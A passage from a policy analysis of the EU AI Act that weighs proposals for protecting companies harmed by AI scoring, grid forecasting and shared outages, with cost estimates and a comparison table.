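The Commission could plausibly add an entry for grid forecasting that does not require the software to be a safety component. The entry would cover the imbalance forecast that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude, but it would conflict with the aim of the 2026 amendments, which was to keep optimisation software out of the high-risk category. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), either institution can block such a delegated act by objecting within three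 months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The risk condition is the obstacle to covering purely economic harm to companies. Article 7(1) does not limit fundamental rights to those of natural persons, as the exemption in Article 6(3) does, so the Commission could argue that a credit model that wrongly rejects sound companies harms their freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter protects. The argument is weak, because a bank that declines a loan is exercising the same freedom, and the recitals justify the list mainly by harm to people. A delegated act based on companies' losses alone would probably not survive a challenge in the Court of Justice. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that loan refusals had closed pharmacies or stopped deliveries to hospitals.

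Article 7(2) lists 11 criteria for assessing the risk. Some, such as an imbalance of power, would favour a small company, but others would not. The Commission must consider how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and only outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights automatically count as hard to reverse, so a lost contract might not. The Commission must also consider harm that has already happened, for example in reports to authorities, but the high-risk rules don't require providers of unlisted systems to report incidents.

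Choosing between supplier companies fits none of the eight areas in Annex III, so only the legislature could add it. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the annex needs new areas.

Even then, the dropped supplier would gain only limited protection. The provider would have to test the scoring program's data and accuracy, which should reduce mistakes. But each provider tests its own system, so ten programs could all pass and still reject the same sound company. The supplier could demand an explanation under Article 86 only if it could show an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. Listing would help somewhat with outages, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults.

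### Moving uses into sector law

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, propose shortening Annex III instead, by moving credit scoring and insurance into financial law and AI at work into a separate directive. In their view, banks and insurers already have risk management rules that are often more detailed than the AI Act's, so the overlap adds work without much extra protection. They would update sector law wherever the Act currently requires more, for instance on human oversight.

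Adding a duty of human oversight to the banking rules on internal models could help companies that borrow, although Hacker, Kilian and Costas do not make that argument. The duty could then cover loans to companies as well as individuals, whereas the same duty in the AI Act applies only to systems that assess individuals. But the legislature might equally copy the Act's limit to natural persons. No comparable sector law exists for a manufacturer's choice of suppliers.

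The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, with support from the German AI Association, an industry body. It found that some companies respond to the Act by avoiding high-risk products or positioning themselves to reduce their exposure to it. A longer Annex III could therefore lead some vendors to withdraw useful tools and others to relabel them.

### Rights for companies that AI systems assess

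A company could instead have a right against whoever uses the score. Existing laws already contain the parts of such a right, though for other relationships:

1. A buyer that drops or rejects a company tells it if an automated score materially influenced the decision.
2. On request, the buyer gives the main reasons and the data behind them.
3. The company can correct factual errors, such as late deliveries that belonged to another firm.
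4. A person reconsiders the decision using the corrected data, and the buyer remains free to choose someone else.

The word "materially" extends the right beyond decisions that a machine makes alone. If the right covered only those decisions, as in GDPR Article 22 and South Africa's section 71, a manufacturer could often avoid it by having a purchasing manager review each score.

This right is the most direct remedy for the dropped supplier. It could also expose shared errors, because a supplier rejected by ten manufacturers could compare their reasons and find the same unpaid invoice in all ten, a pattern no manufacturer could discover alone. The right would help less if the data were correct but the model's assessment of them was wrong. It would do nothing about a grid forecast or an outage, since neither is a decision about a company.

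Lawmakers could limit the right to smaller companies, which have less bargaining power. The 2026 regulation added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises to the AI Act, so a legal boundary already exists. But the Act uses company size to lighten the duties of firms that supply or use AI, not to protect firms that AI assesses. Under EU definitions, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and a medium-sized one has fewer than 250, so a right for small enterprises alone would exclude the supplier with 60 employees.

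The main drawback would be paperwork about routine changes, because firms change suppliers often and would have to send a notice each time they ended a relationship. Lawmakers could reduce this by requiring reasons only on request, or only when the buyer accounts for a large share of the supplier's sales. Buyers would also object that detailed reasons help suppliers manipulate their scores. That objection is stronger for the scoring formula than for facts such as delivery dates, which an honest supplier can check against its own records.

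### Public oversight without an individual victim

Smuha proposes three mechanisms modelled on environmental law:

- **Public oversight.** Organisations would assess a system's effects on society before using it and publish the assessment. For projects with considerable effects, especially in the public sector, outsiders could comment. Independent audits would follow.
- **Public monitoring.** A new or existing agency would collect independent information about AI's effects over time, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution.
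- **Procedural rights.** Anyone could request information about AI that public authorities use, comment on planned projects, and challenge decisions that broke the rules, without having to show individual harm.

The final AI Act partly addressed one of Smuha's objections to the 2021 draft by allowing any natural or legal person to complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Act's requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights excludes critical infrastructure.

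Smuha's oversight mechanism could fill that gap for a public grid operator. Before relying on a new forecasting program, the operator would have to explain what might happen if the forecast were wrong in very cold weather. Engineers, hospitals and large customers could respond. The operator would need to keep some details secret for security, so outsiders might see only a summary.

Under Smuha's proposed rights, a parts supplier could comment on a city's plan to score bidders with AI and challenge the city if it ignored the required assessment. These rights would be harder to apply to a private car manufacturer's purchasing decisions. Smuha would explore extending them to private settings where AI significantly affects a societal interest, while respecting business secrets, but the clearest example is social media, which is very different from one manufacturer's purchasing department.

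Monitoring may help companies more than the rights would. An agency could track how many manufacturers use the same scoring model, or how many organisations an AI outage affects, which would reveal patterns that no single buyer can see. Smuha acknowledges that abstract interests such as the rule of law are hard to measure. Lost contracts, outages and hours without power are much easier to count, although companies would have to disclose which systems they use.

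Smuha also warns that many societal risks are not specific to AI, and that remedies that also cover other causes may work better. Any EU measure would need to be proportionate and have a suitable legal basis. An agency that counted only AI failures might miss a faulty update such as CrowdStrike's, which did similar damage without an AI decision.

### Firmer use of existing law

Kommerskollegium wants authorities to recognise collective societal risks within the current framework. It asks for better access to data, better tools for assessing risk and more effective supervision. Because AI systems operate across borders, it also wants governments to discuss at the World Trade Organization how these systems affect trade.

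In the grid example, an inspector can already ask how a critical operator prepares for a failed forecast. The Commission could also use its final guidelines to fully apply the new rule that software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Neither step needs legislation, but some forecasting tools would remain outside the high-risk category.

Better enforcement would do little for the dropped supplier, because the manufacturer has probably broken no rule. A competition authority might act if a dominant buyer excluded suppliers unfairly, but access to more data would not give it a general power to correct wrong scores. Better enforcement works best where authorities fail to enforce an existing duty, as happened with the Platform-to-Business Regulation.

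Enforcement also depends on staff. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time employees to supervise it, depending on the authorities the state already had. In the interviews by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, predicted that authorities would lack the personnel to bring cases. An authority with five people is unlikely to spend much time on systems outside the high-risk category.

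### Wider assessments of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues would change the AI Act's definition of systemic risk so that it is no longer limited to risks specific to the most advanced models and no longer requires a significant impact on the EU market. Until the legislature makes these changes, they want guidelines or a new recital to clarify that market impact includes effects on fundamental rights. They also want assessments under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act to cover collective harms explicitly.

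The first change would help the rejected supplier if all ten scoring programs used the same general-purpose model, because the provider could no longer argue that weaker models make the same mistakes. The second change might hurt the supplier. The definition currently recognises a market impact that results simply from a model's reach. Hacker and colleagues would remove the market condition and rely on the definition's other grounds, which are effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society in general. Losses spread across a few hundred companies are easier to classify as a market impact than as any of these effects. A definition that accepted either a market impact or one of the other effects would avoid this problem.

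Wider definitions also do not settle who should assess a risk that arises between models. Programs from ten vendors might make the same mistake because their training data is similar, but each vendor can test only its own program. An authority would have to compare the programs, and it would need access to all ten.

The reformers propose a joint assessment for AI built into large platforms. The platform would examine how AI changes its existing risks, the AI provider would examine how the platform spreads the model's errors, and both would look for risks that exist only in combination. The 2026 regulation partly provides for this. It gives the Commission powers under the AI Act over AI systems built into very large platforms, makes the platform's risk assessment the starting point, and lets Digital Services Act enforcers ask the AI Office for its opinion. But according to recital 32, authorities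 can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which limits how closely they can work together.

Hacker and colleagues cite critics who fear that providers would produce duplicate assessments that look reassuring but leave the actual risks uncertain. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario point out that engineers, lawyers and social scientists can model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways and have no agreed method for choosing between them. A broader definition makes both problems worse unless the authorities also publish indicators, such as the number of organisations that would stop working if a model failed.

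### Duties that grow with an organisation's importance

Supply-chain research suggests another approach, in which duties depend on how much damage an organisation's failure would do to others. Applying this approach to AI is an inference from that research and from bank regulation. Hacker and colleagues' warning about small systems inside critical infrastructure also supports it.

An authority could calculate a risk index like the one Diem and colleagues developed from Hungarian tax records. It would notify firms above a certain level, along with their main customers and lenders. If one of those customers or lenders planned to end a contract with such a firm or refuse it credit because of an automated score, it would first need a person to check the data and consider who else depends on the firm.

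Very few decisions would need this check. Only 165 of the 91,595 Hungarian firms each affected more than 1 per cent of the economy. If ten customers scored each firm once a year, only 1,650 of the roughly 916,000 scores would concern those 165 firms. The same principle would cover a grid operator's forecasts whether or not the software counts as a safety component, and could extend supervision of shared AI suppliers beyond finance.

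Identifying the right firms would be difficult, because tax records do not describe products and the group of riskiest firms changes quickly. A firm that learned it was irreplaceable could raise its prices, and a leaked list would help attackers choose targets. The approach would also do nothing for the other firms, including most of those that a wrong score might ruin, so it is better suited to addressing cascades than unfairness to individual companies.

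### The case for changing nothing

All these proposals have drawbacks. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the existing rules will work for individuals, let alone companies. In interviews by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, both companies and civil society groups were wary of reopening the Act. Companies wanted clearer guidance, while civil society groups feared that new negotiations would weaken protections for people, a fear that someone concerned about the dropped supplier could share.

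When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated these costs for an average high-risk system, which it assumed cost €170,000 to develop:

| Cost | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data, documentation and information duties | About €10,000, or €6,000–7,000 after deducting what firms would do anyway | Provider |
| Accuracy and robustness, if the firm does not already follow standard practice | €10,733 | Provider |
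| Outside review of the system's documentation, where required | €3,000–7,500 | Provider |
| Human oversight, where appropriate | €5,000–8,000 a year | Each user |

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that compliance for all high-risk systems would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, assuming that they make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications. The Commission also considered imposing the duties on every AI application, which would cost at most about €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for verification, but it preferred to regulate only high-risk uses.

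These estimates leave out a potentially much larger expense, the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEPS (2021), a think tank in Brussels, estimated that one could cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a firm without one, the first year could therefore cost more than developing the average AI system. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, included this cost, but ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system.

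Neither side's figures are up to date. In recital 2 of the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities have made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also lets smaller firms use simpler documentation and quality management, which should reduce their costs.

For company scoring, the users' costs could matter more than the vendor's. Suppose 100 manufacturers use one supplier-scoring program. The vendor's cost of €6,000 to €7,000 comes to less than €70 per manufacturer, but human oversight would cost each manufacturer €6,500 a year, or €650,000 in total. To justify this, oversight would have to prevent one stoppage like the latch maker's, with €10.4 million in lost sales, about every 16 years. It would actually have to prevent them more often, because lost sales overstate the economic damage.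 Oversight might meet that standard, but nobody has measured how many such stoppages it would prevent.

Leaving the rules unchanged also has drawbacks. The Commission accepted in 2021 that the duties could make the uses they do not cover more attractive to AI providers, which supports Paz's concern about risk moving to whatever the law leaves out. Vendors can already follow voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, and a manufacturer could demand this when it buys a program, but the suppliers that the program scores have no such leverage.

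The table applies each proposal to the three cases from the comparison of systemic-risk laws: ten manufacturers whose programs all reject one sound supplier, a grid forecast that contributes to a power cut, and a day-long outage at an AI company that several organisations use.

| Proposal | Rejection by many buyers | Bad grid forecast | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses in Annex III | Only if the legislature adds an area, and without testing for shared errors | Yes, through a new entry for forecasting | Partly, because listed systems must be resilient to faults |
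| Sector law instead of Annex III | No, though companies seeking credit might benefit | No | No |
| Rights for assessed companies | Yes, through reasons, correction and review | No | No |
| Smuha's mechanisms | Monitoring could reveal the pattern, but the rights mainly concern public bodies | Yes for a public operator, within the limits of security | Monitoring could show who depends on the supplier |
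| Firmer use of existing law | Very little, except against a dominant buyer | Partly, through inspections and the final guidelines | Partly, where resilience, cybersecurity or financial rules apply |
| Reforms of Hacker and colleagues | Possibly, if the programs share a general-purpose model | No duties for a specialist model unless the legislature also extends them | Possibly, if the assessment covers dependence on the model |
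| Duties based on network importance | Yes, if the index identifies the supplier | Yes, through duties on the operator | Yes, if the index includes technology suppliers |
| No change | No remedy for the supplier | The operator must prepare for a power failure, but no law sets a standard for the forecast | Direct EU oversight only if the supplier is critical to finance |
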